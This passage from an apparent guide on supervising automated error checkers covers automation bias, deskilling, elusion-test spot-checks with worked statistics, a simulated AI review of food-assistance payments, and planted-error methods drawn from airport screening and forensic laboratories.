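Making people answer for their decisions can reduce automation bias, at least in students. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reused their simulated flight task and held some participants accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer omission and commission errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors with an aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

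The professional pilots in Mosier and colleagues' 1998 study did not respond the same way. Pilots already answer for the safety of a flight, so another reminder of that responsibility may add little. Auditors and lawyers who sign for their work are probably more like pilots than like students in this respect.

An experiment by Kupfer and colleagues on AI dashboards for selecting job applicants also supports this. According to Romeo and Conti, people checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly after learning that it could make mistakes, but stressing their responsibility made no significant difference. More thorough checking led to better decisions. A manager would therefore do better to show analysts a recent error by the checker than to remind them that they are responsible.

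In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues offered the most accurate 10% of participants a £0.75 bonus on top of a £1.95 payment, but this made no meaningful difference. Most participants may have thought they were unlikely to win, or may already have been trying as hard as they could. A larger bonus might work better, but it can't help someone who doesn't understand the rule that a figure breaks.

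Accountability can also do harm if it covers only one kind of mistake. Analysts who hear only about errors they missed have a reason to confirm every flag, and analysts whose manager counts only finished items have a reason to accept all of the checker's results. When managers discuss results with analysts, they should cover both missed errors and wrongly changed items, and look at the evidence the analyst used as well as the verdict.

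### Keeping some cases for unaided work

A period of unaided work can restore attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had participants fly a simulator for three 30-minute sessions while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges. All groups were poor at noticing the routine's failures during the first 40 minutes. Everyone in one group, and only those who had monitored poorly in another, then took over the gauges for ten minutes. After the routine resumed, both groups noticed significantly more of its failures than before.

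The results support a brief return to manual work, whether for everyone or only for those who need it. But the experiment ended about 40 minutes after the routine resumed, so it cannot show whether an analyst who works unaided on Monday will still be more alert on Thursday.

An analyst who always works with a checker may also lose skill, though more slowly than attention, and become worse at finding the errors the checker misses. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four centres in Poland. Doctors there had begun using AI to help them find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, but still did some examinations without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three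 months after.

The drop of six percentage points is large for such a short period, and it occurred among experienced doctors doing their normal work. But the study compared 795 examinations before the change with 648 after it and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The doctors may also have become less attentive rather than less skilled, if they had grown used to waiting for the AI to mark something.

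Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring an independent judgement before showing the AI's answer may help preserve diagnostic skill. Nobody has yet established how much unaided work an analyst needs to keep that skill.

Analysts practicing unaided review would see more errors in flagged items than in randomly chosen ones. In the imaginary team, 50 flagged items would contain about 12 errors, compared with only one on average in 50 random items. The team has to review the flagged items anyway, so it can use them for practice by hiding the checker's marks until the analyst has reached a verdict. Seeing the marks afterward gives the analyst a second chance to find an error they overlooked.

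### A worked review screen

Suppose the imaginary team rebuilds its screen for the 650 items it flags each week. Each item opens beside the relevant source passages and a link to the full source, but the screen hides what the checker suspects. The analyst reads for the usual five minutes, then records a first verdict and marks where any error is.

The screen then shows the checker's marks and the passages they are based on, without a written explanation. The analyst compares these with the first verdict, records a final one and marks the line in the source that supports it, whether they confirm or dismiss the flag. A colleague corrects confirmed errors.

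| Extra step | Time | Extra hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Record a first verdict and its location | 10 seconds per flag | 1.8 |
| Compare it with the checker's marks and passages | 33 seconds per flag | 6.0 |
| Record a final verdict and the supporting line | 15 seconds per flag | 2.7 |
| Colleague finds the place again before correcting | 2 minutes per confirmed error | 4.8 |
| Total | | 15.3 |

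The 33 seconds is the average time per correct judgement with passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment. The other times are assumptions, which a team should replace with its own, since reviewing a contract could take much longer than checking a fact in a news article. The last step is based on analysts confirming 144 of the 160 real errors, as before.

The new screen raises weekly review time from about 54 hours to 69. If each escaped error wastes ten hours, having analysts judge first makes up for the extra time once they catch about 1.5 more errors a week. That would be a small improvement, from 90% of flagged errors to 91%.

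If the team has only 54 hours, however, the longer procedure would leave about 150 of the lowest-scoring flags unread, and these would contain roughly 13 errors. To correct as many errors as before, analysts would have to catch about 98% of the errors in the flags they did read. The experiments on judging first give no reason to expect so large an improvement.

A team that is short of time could keep the quicker parts. It could show the passages on every item, ask for a supporting line after every verdict and leave corrections with the original analyst. It could also hide the checker's marks on one flag in ten, chosen at random. This would take about 3.5 extra hours a week. Analysts with only 54 hours would reach roughly 40 fewer flags, and to make up for that they would need to catch about 92% of the errors in the flags they read.

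## Drawing a spot-check from the items the checker passed

Reviewing flags reveals the checker's false alarms but not its misses. The imaginary team would see the same 650 flags and confirm the same 160 errors whether the 9,350 items the checker passed contained 40 errors or 400. The checker's recall would be 80% in the first case and 29% in the second. The team can only tell these cases apart by reviewing items that the checker passed.

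### The elusion test

Lawyers have developed this kind of spot-check furthest. A party to a lawsuit can show that its search was reasonably complete with an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents its classifier left out and count the relevant ones. EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019) describe two main ways to estimate recall, an elusion test and a sample of the whole collection.

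Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* describes the routine on one widely used review platform. The manager chooses a cut-off score, and the software draws a random sample from the unread documents below it. Reviewers mark each one as relevant or not. The manager then either accepts the resulting elusion rate and closes the project, or resumes the review. During the test, the software disables the other review queues and stops updating its model, so the set being tested stays the same. It also counts skipped documents as relevant, so reviewers can't lower the rate by skipping awkward cases.

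A team that checks payments or claims could adapt the test as follows:

1. List every item the checker passed during a set period and freeze the list. Files that the checker could not read go on a separate list, because it never judged them.
2. Have software draw the sample at random, so that each item has the same chance of selection. Nobody may swap an item because its file is long or its source is hard to get.
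3. Remove the checker's score and verdict, along with any notes an analyst has left.
4. Give the items to a qualified person who has not worked on them and who can see the original sources.
5. Calculate the elusion rate and recall, with a range for each.
6. Correct the errors, look for similar ones among the other passes, and follow a rule set in advance about which results call for a larger sample.

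The last step matters even when the rate is low. EDRM/Duke Law suggest that lawyers consider how important the missed documents are, as well as how many there may be. In a payments team, one sham supplier's invoice that the checker passed could lead an investigator to twenty more.

### From a sample to an estimate

Suppose an independent reviewer checks 1,000 of the 9,350 items the checker passed and finds four errors. The estimated elusion rate is 4 ÷ 1,000, or 0.4%, which implies about 37 missed errors among all the passed items. If analysts found 160 errors among the items it flagged, the checker's estimated recall is 160 ÷ (160 + 37), or 81%.

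Both figures are close to the truth, but the next sample of 1,000 might contain one error or eight. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) recommend using a binomial calculator to calculate the uncertainty when errors are rare. For four errors in 1,000, it gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.11% to 1.02%. The passed items could therefore contain between 10 and 95 errors, and recall could be between 63% and 94%.

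Lawyers often ask for a sample of about 2,400 documents because it has a margin of error of two percentage points. Grossman and Cormack point out that this margin is a percentage of the whole collection, so it can be larger than the quantity being estimated. For the imaginary team, two percent of the items the checker passed would be 187 items, but only 40 contain errors. In practice the interval for a rare error is narrower, but nobody can calculate it until they have read the sample.

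A search can also have a low elusion rate but very poor recall. In an example from Grossman and Cormack, a search that finds nothing in a collection where 1% of documents are relevant has an elusion rate of only 1% but a recall of zero.

The same thing can happen with a checker that finds some errors. Suppose another team also has 650 flags and 9,350 passes, but only 50 of its 10,000 items are wrong, and its checker flags just ten of them. The other 40 are among the passes, so the elusion rate is 0.43%, the same as the imaginary team's, but recall is 20% instead of 80%. The manager can decide whether to read more passes from the elusion rate alone, but needs to know how many errors the checker found to judge how good it is at finding them.

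### How many items to read

In a random sample of 300 passes, each of the 40 errors has about a 96.8% chance of being left out. About 27% of such samples (0.968^40) would therefore contain none of the errors. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the team would need to read about 675 passes.

A clean sample still puts a limit on how bad things could be. If a share p of items is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

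(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the team finds no errors in 300 items, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the passes are wrong.

| Passes read | Hours at five minutes each | Errors expected | Chance of finding none | Upper limit if none found |
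|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 1.3 | 27% | 1.0% (93 misses) |
| 675 | 56 | 2.9 | 5% | 0.44% (42 misses) |
| 1,000 | 83 | 4.3 | 1% | 0.30% (28 misses) |
| 1,600 | 133 | 6.8 | Under 0.1% | 0.19% (18 misses) |

Grossman and Cormack give a slightly higher limit of 0.23% for a clean sample of 1,600. They use a two-sided interval, which leaves only a 2.5% chance at the upper end, so the 3 in the formula becomes 3.7.

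The rule also explains why Lijo's break-even rate of 0.85% required about 350 clean audits in a row, since 3 ÷ 350 is 0.86%. But a team with a true elusion rate of 0.43%, half the break-even rate, would get a clean sample of 350 only about 22% of the time, so it would usually fail the test. A fairer test uses a larger sample and tolerates a few errors. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if the sample contains one error, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. The team has to fix the sample size beforehand, because if it keeps drawing until the result looks acceptable, the limit no longer holds.

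### When the independent reviewer makes mistakes

These calculations assume that the person doing the spot-check catches every error. In the earlier example of hard and easy errors, people caught only half of the errors that had fooled the checker. A reviewer with that catch rate would find about two errors in a sample of 1,000 passes instead of four. The estimated number of misses would fall to 19, and estimated recall would rise to 89%. The upper limit from a clean sample would also be too low. It should be 3 divided by the product of the sample size and the reviewer's catch rate, so a clean sample of 300 would support a limit of 2%, not 1%.

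A manager who knows the reviewer's catch rate, perhaps from a test with planted errors, can correct the estimate by dividing it by that rate. A sample this small is not enough on its own to determine the catch rate.

Wrongly marking sound items as errors biases the estimate upward, and when errors are rare this bias can be much larger than the bias from missed errors. If the reviewer objects to 1% of the sound items, a sample of 1,000 would produce about ten false errors alongside the four real ones, and the elusion rate would appear to be 1.4%. A second person should check each apparent error against the source, which adds little work because there are so few.

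### Elusion tests that looked too good

O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, examined the elusion test during a lawsuit over the accounts of a failed Irish insurer. Ten experienced barristers searched 169,000 documents for ten topics, once with a leading commercial tool and once with a tool that Grossman and Cormack had developed. For six topics, the researchers estimated the commercial tool's recall in two ways. In the elusion test, the original reviewers read a sample of the documents they had not seen. In the other, an independent reviewer read a mixture of documents that one tool, both or neither had brought up for review, without seeing how anyone had marked them.

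| Topic | Recall from the elusion test | Recall from the blind mixed sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 55% |

The elusion test gave the higher recall estimate for five of the six topics, by 16 to 36 percentage points. One reason is that its formula counts every document that reviewers marked relevant as truly relevant, and ignores the relevant ones they read and rejected. The reviewers also knew that the sample was supposed to contain nothing relevant and that the job was nearly over. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues), another account of the project, argues that reviewers in this position apply a stricter standard of relevance, consciously or not, because finding little makes their recall look better.

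Using different reviewers did not reliably solve the problem. When other barristers reread the elusion samples, estimated recall fell from 91% to 40% for topic 9 but rose from 67% to 93% for topic 7. For one vaguely defined topic, both groups' reviews gave estimates of 98% or more. Harbison and colleagues explain that reviewers could justify marking almost everything in that sample as irrelevant.

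The size of the gap is uncertain. Grossman and Cormack took part in the study and own the trademark on the rival tool, which did better. O'Halloran and colleagues also report 69% recall for the commercial tool on topic 3 in the blind sample, while Harbison and colleagues report 88%. The 88% figure would shrink the gap on that topic to one point.

Relevance is also partly a matter of opinion. Pairs of barristers agreed on 56% to 97% of the documents they both read, depending on the topic. Where solicitors checked the work, they disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. A spot-check reviewer's verdict on a document is therefore only a second opinion. A finance team should have fewer disputes about whether an invoice total matches the ledger, but it may have just as many about whether a payment is suspicious.

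A more recent case shows a similar gap. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion test found no relevant documents among those the classifier had discarded. The tool therefore reported 100% recall. A blind expert review of a sample from the whole collection put recall at 64%. The elusion test was right about the discarded documents, but it didn't cover other relevant documents that human reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. According to Legal IT Insider's *Gen AI TAR*, the expert read 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant, so the 64% has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is too small to explain the difference from 100%.

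Relativity says its test does not check for human error. According to an ACEDS article, courts in two large US cases, one about assaults on Uber passengers and one about insulin prices, have refused to accept an elusion sample alone. The article's author works for an e-discovery company and has advised the plaintiffs in both cases.

### One blind sample of flags and passes

Grossman and Cormack recommend sampling everything the review has dealt with, including the documents that people read. Their standard design takes 400 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 400 they marked irrelevant and 1,600 that the classifier excluded. Software shuffles these together. A lawyer who knows the case then judges each one without knowing its score, earlier marking or source group.

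For the imaginary team, the three groups are the flags that analysts confirmed, the flags they dismissed and the passes. As before, analysts confirm 144 of the 160 real errors among the flags and wrongly dismiss the other 16. A typical result might look like this:

| Group | Items | Sample | Errors in the sample | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that analysts confirmed | 144 | 100 | 100 | 144 |
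| Flags that analysts dismissed | 506 | 200 | 6 | 15 |
| Passes | 9,350 | 1,000 | 4 | 37 |

The estimated recall of the whole review, checker and analysts together, is 144 ÷ (144 + 15 + 37), or 73%. The true figure is 72%. An elusion test would have given 144 ÷ (144 + 37), or 80%, because it leaves out the errors that analysts saw and dismissed. Most of the uncertainty comes from the four errors in the passes. Even if the other two estimates were exact, recall could range from 57% to 85%.

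Mixing the groups also helps the reviewer. Someone who reads 1,000 passed items will find about four errors and may stop expecting any. In the mixed sample, about one item in 12 contains an error. Kunar and colleagues' participants missed a much smaller share of cancers when cancers were common, so a sample with more errors may help the reviewer catch a larger share of them.

The full sample of 1,300 items would take about 108 hours to review. Few teams could do that every week, but a team could spread the work over a month, at 27 hours a week, if the checker's performance stays fairly steady for that long.

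A team can also mix the blind judgements into the normal work instead of leaving them to the end. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two such strategies and illustrates them with the Irish lawsuit. Both aim to compare the recall of a review that uses a classifier with the recall that people would have achieved by reading every document. This is a fairer standard than perfect recall, since Grossman and Cormack note that two equally competent reviewers typically agree on only about 70% of the documents that either marks as relevant. A checking team could apply the idea by adding 100 randomly chosen passes a week to the analysts' queue and making them look just like the flags. This would take about eight hours a week and turn up an error roughly every two or three weeks, less often if analysts overlook some.

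### What the count says about attention

If analysts don't review the items the checker passed, a spot-check of those items measures only the checker's performance. The elusion rate would be the same whether the analysts read every flag carefully or approved the whole queue unread. The sample of dismissed flags is better for assessing the analysts, because an analyst had a chance to catch each error in it.

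If analysts do read the passes, the spot-check measures the errors that remain after both the checker and the analysts have finished. Twelve remaining errors could mean that analysts caught 28 of the checker's 40 misses, or that the checker missed only 12 and analysts caught none. The log of corrections would show 28 corrections in the first case and none in the second. In principle, a manager could then calculate the analysts' catch rate in the first case as 28 ÷ (28 + 12), or 70%.

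In practice, the number of remaining errors is too uncertain to give a useful catch rate. A sample of 1,000 passed items would contain only about one of the 12 remaining errors. Finding one is consistent with anything from almost no remaining errors to 52, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 35% to 99%. One error is also too few to split by analyst. Random spot-checks can show that too many errors are escaping, but the team needs a different test to find out whether a particular analyst has stopped looking.

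### Random, weighted and unannounced samples

A manager who knows where errors are likely may want to look there first. In the imaginary team, a risky group of 1,000 passes contains 20 of the 40 misses, and the remaining 8,350 contain the other 20. The table compares four ways of choosing 300 passes. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how far the estimated number of misses typically falls from the true 40.

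| How the team draws 300 passes | Errors expected | Typical error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all passes | 1.3 | 35 misses |
| 150 from the risky group, 150 from the rest | 3.4 | 35 misses |
| 75 from the risky group, 225 from the rest | 2.0 | 31 misses |
| All from the risky group | 6.0 | No estimate for the rest |

An even split finds more than twice as many errors as a simple random sample, but its estimate of the total is no more precise. Each error found in the risky group stands for about seven misses, while each one found in the rest stands for about 56, so one more or one fewer error from the larger group shifts the estimate by about 56. The manager has to scale up each group's errors separately. Dividing 3.4 errors by 300 items would give an elusion rate of 1.1%, more than twice the true rate.

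Targeted searches are better for finding errors than for counting them. Grossman and Cormack suggest running keyword searches through the excluded documents to see whether the classifier has overlooked a whole category. They compare this to the way accountants sample in an audit, and consider it very effective when relevant items are rare and the searcher can guess what the missing ones look like. An investigator could search the passed items for suppliers that recently changed their bank details. The team could also draw extra items from just below the threshold, which is most useful when it is considering moving the threshold. Neither method replaces the random sample, because only a random sample can turn up a kind of error nobody has thought of.

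The timing of a spot-check also affects what it finds. If everyone knows that it covers the last Friday of the month, staff may take more care that day, and a fraudster inside the company can avoid it. Items from a fixed date also represent the rest of the month poorly if the work varies. To keep the workload predictable, the team can check a fixed number of items each week and let software choose them at random from the whole week, after the work on them is finished.

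Weekly samples also reveal sudden changes sooner. Suppose the team reads 75 passes a week instead of 300 once a month, and orders a larger sample whenever it finds two or more errors in a week. With the usual 40 misses, the team would order a larger sample by chance in about 4% of weeks. If a new type of fraud raised the misses to 200, it would order one in about 48% of weeks, so it would have a 73% chance of noticing within two weeks. If the team instead sampled monthly and drew its sample just before the fraud began, it would not discover the fraud for four weeks.

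### Checking food-assistance payments that AI did not flag

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, already relies on random spot-checks. Each month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate, which is the total overpaid and underpaid as a share of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits.

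*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) used these audited cases to simulate reviews that staff could carry out before paying benefits, and compared three ways of choosing what to check. In the data, 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) started with payment error rates of 6% or higher.

| Method | What staff check | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
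|---|---|---|
| AI only | Possible errors that the AI flags | 19 of 27 |
| Risk only | The cases that a statistical model ranks as riskiest | 25 of 27 |
| Combined | All the AI's flags, then unflagged cases in order of risk | 26 of 27 |

The AI-only method fell short because some errors don't show up in the file. The simulated AI could detect that a caseworker had mistyped the wages on a payslip, but not that someone in the household had an unreported job. In Massachusetts, staff had checked every flagged case while the error rate was still above 6%. Ordinary review of unflagged cases gave them a chance to find some of the remaining errors. In the median jurisdiction where both methods worked, reviewing by risk alone cost about seven times as much as the combined method.

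These results depend on assumed success rates, since no state had tested such a tool. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that staff would correct 80% of those, spending five minutes on each flag. An ordinary check of one part of a case took ten minutes and had a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. The results depended most on the range of errors the AI could detect. With a narrower range, the AI-only method succeeded in 14 jurisdictions and the combined method in 25. With a range that included unreported income, both methods succeeded in all 27.

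In the simulation, staff did the extra reviews of unflagged cases in order of risk, to correct as many errors as possible. Because these cases were not a random sample, the findings could not be used to estimate the error rate among the cases staff never reached. A state that adopted the combined method would still need its monthly random sample to find out whether its error rate had fallen below 6%.

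That sample works partly because auditors gather information not in the original file. Someone spot-checking supplier payments could do the same by calling the supplier at a number from an older record.

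## Planting known errors to test and sustain attention

Random spot-checks turn up too few errors to judge individual analysts, but a manager can get more evidence by planting errors, which means putting items known to be wrong into the normal workload. The manager knows how many errors were planted, so they can calculate the share that analysts catch. Planted errors might also keep analysts alert by making errors less rare, but the evidence that they sustain attention is weaker than the evidence that they measure it.

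### Why people miss rare errors

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts show the same effect in their daily work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in other ways, since radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study,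 but they would probably try at least as hard when they believed the patients were real.

The frequency of each kind of target also matters. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The imaginary team's 40 misses make up 0.43% of its passes. If they fall evenly into four types, each type makes up about 0.1% of passes.

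People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them apart from other things (lower sensitivity) or because they want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was an average of 1.8 standard deviations stricter, a very large shift, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. A remedy that only relaxes the criterion will produce more false alarms as well as more catches.

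The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that told people after every picture whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. This result comes from comparing different studies, and the overall shift may be overestimated because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. Still, it is a reason not to build a review screen that tells analysts they were right each time they pass a sound item. Feedback on planted errors should have the opposite effect, because it reminds analysts that errors occur.

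### Making targets less rare

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) summarises several methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 to help people find rare targets. A second searcher helped little, because both people tended to miss the same targets. Adding common decoys worked only if they belonged to the same category as the rare target. For example, frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a gun.

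Short bursts of pictures with many targets worked better. The researchers placed ten bursts of 40 pictures each among 1,000 pictures, 2% of which contained a target. Half of the pictures in each burst contained a target, and people received feedback on the burst pictures. Their miss rate was then no higher for rare targets than for common ones, but they also raised more false alarms.

Airport screeners also improved when given a burst of frequent targets. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study in which Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained screeners five sets of X-rays to search for guns, knives and bombs. The weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. Screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. According to Chen and Howe, the screeners' sensitivity rose as well, unlike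 that of the participants in the 2007 study.

Chen and Howe point out that the benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen pictures, so they tried keeping targets common throughout. They added enough pictures with known targets that 44% of all pictures contained one, and kept the workload the same by having one person view each real picture instead of two. In their more realistic experiment, students looked for blurred discs that imitated tumours. Students viewing alone probably found more of the real targets than pairs did, but their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell pictures with targets from those without, did not improve, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

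More false alarms would be a serious problem for the imaginary team if its analysts read the passes. The passes include 9,310 sound items, so each rise of one percentage point in the false alarm rate would create about 93 extra disputes a week.

### Becker's experiments with known targets

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested planted targets in four experiments. Students looked for a letter T among similar Ls and, in the last three experiments, also for an O among Qs. Each student did one block of ordinary displays and another with 50 extra displays added. After an extra display, a red circle usually showed where the target had been. The researchers counted only the ordinary displays in the results.

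| Experiment | Students | What it tested | Result on ordinary displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | Extra displays in one batch or scattered | Both improved detection |
| 2 | 160 | How often the planted targets matched each real target | More matches gave a larger benefit |
| 3 | 32 | Where students looked | Targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6% |
| 4 | 81 | Planted targets with or without feedback | Targets found rose from 68.7% to 74.4% |

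False alarms were very rare in all four experiments and did not increase. That is more encouraging than Chen and Howe's result, but a T is hard to confuse with anything else once a person looks straight at it, while a suspicious payment is easier to mistake for a sound one.

The clearest lesson for designing planted errors comes from the second experiment, in which students given planted targets of only one kind became better at finding that kind but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested why. Students looked first at letters that resembled the commonly planted target, and the share of real targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. On displays without a target, they looked at about as many letters as before (16.8 compared with 16.5), so they were not searching more thoroughly.

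In the fourth experiment, planted targets helped by a similar amount with and without feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by changing people's estimates of how common each target is. But the experiment had 81 students, so it could have missed a modest effect of feedback. The rarer kind of planted target brought a small benefit with feedback and none without it. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, especially after a miss, because someone who overlooks a planted target and isn't told has no reason to think that targets are common.

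The rate of planted targets was far higher than most offices could manage. The extra displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25% in the first experiment, when they were scattered, and from 20% to 40% in the second. For comparison, Evans and colleagues' planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and the radiologists still missed 30% of the planted cancers.

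### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for years. Threat image projection is software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that it typically does this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the weapon was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

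The system records whether the screener finds or misses each fictional weapon. In the European Union, screeners who score below a set level must have more training. The system measures only how many weapons a screener finds, so someone who stops nearly every bag could get an excellent score.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019 to find out how many events it takes to score one person fairly. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners instead of luck in which images they saw.

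| Reliability | Suitable for | Events needed, first half-year | Events needed, last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about one person, at a minimum | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Decisions about one person, ideally | 357 | 728 |

If a number of events gives a reliability of r, k times as many give kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). For example, if 100 events give 0.7, 200 give about 0.82. The airport needed more events over time because average scores rose to around 90% and screeners' scores differed less. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images when the average nears 90%.

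The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their bags, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored higher on fictional weapons tended to do better on these tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation in score. However, screeners overall found a larger share of the fictional weapons than of the real items, so their scores overstated how well they would detect a real threat.

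Unrealistic images probably account for some of that gap. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 working screeners to rate 600 images. After the researchers adjusted for how they had chosen the images, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8% when it had placed the weapon in a bag. Screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

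Threat image projection may also improve detection. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports that used it than at those that did not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But detailed performance data are secret, and the airports may have differed in other ways. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who learns that a bag contains no fictional weapon may wrongly assume that it is safe.

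### Letting people see the tool fail

A manager can let analysts experience the checker's failures in training instead of planting errors during normal work. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter made sure they knew about both.

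In the main session, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had seen it miss faults in training, 18% overlooked this one, compared with 80% of those who had only received the warning. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 18% and 22%. The second group had apparently learned more from the first miss than from the warning.

At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Seeing the aid miss faults made students watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded, but did not make them check its diagnoses more carefully. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, wrong diagnoses during training led people to check later diagnoses but not to monitor more closely between alarms.

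Training therefore needs to show analysts the checker both passing wrong items and flagging sound ones with a convincing reason. Even then, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information that contradicted it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, suggest that they may discount that information or look at it without taking it in.

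Manzey and colleagues also found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes did. But three early wrong figures made no difference in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, which suggests that analysts may need to be told plainly that the checker was wrong. Beck's participants received no such explanation in the results described earlier, whereas Bahner's students got feedback after each training unit.

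### Blind tests in a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories regularly test their examiners, but usually tell them which cases are tests. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that examiners may behave differently on such tests and that the results may overstate their accuracy. In a 1977 study, American laboratories made more errors on samples that looked like ordinary cases than on samples they knew to be tests.

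The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, began adding disguised test cases in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division prepares blood samples, drug packets, fingerprints and other evidence, invents the people involved and submits the cases through the police property room. By 2018, the center aimed for test cases to equal about 5% of each section's monthly work.

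Examiners had completed 901 test cases by the end of that year, all satisfactorily. They recognised 51 as tests. Another 40 were second examinations of firearms evidence that examiners knew were part of the programme, so they recognised about 6% of the disguised cases overall, and 11% in the drugs section.

Small details revealed that some cases were tests. Police forms had handwriting that was too neat, and several blood kits had consecutive case numbers. One crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gave a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who correctly identified a test and explained how, and charged $1 for a wrong guess. Staff could then fix the detail that had revealed the test. Without a reward, examiners might not have reported the tests they recognised.

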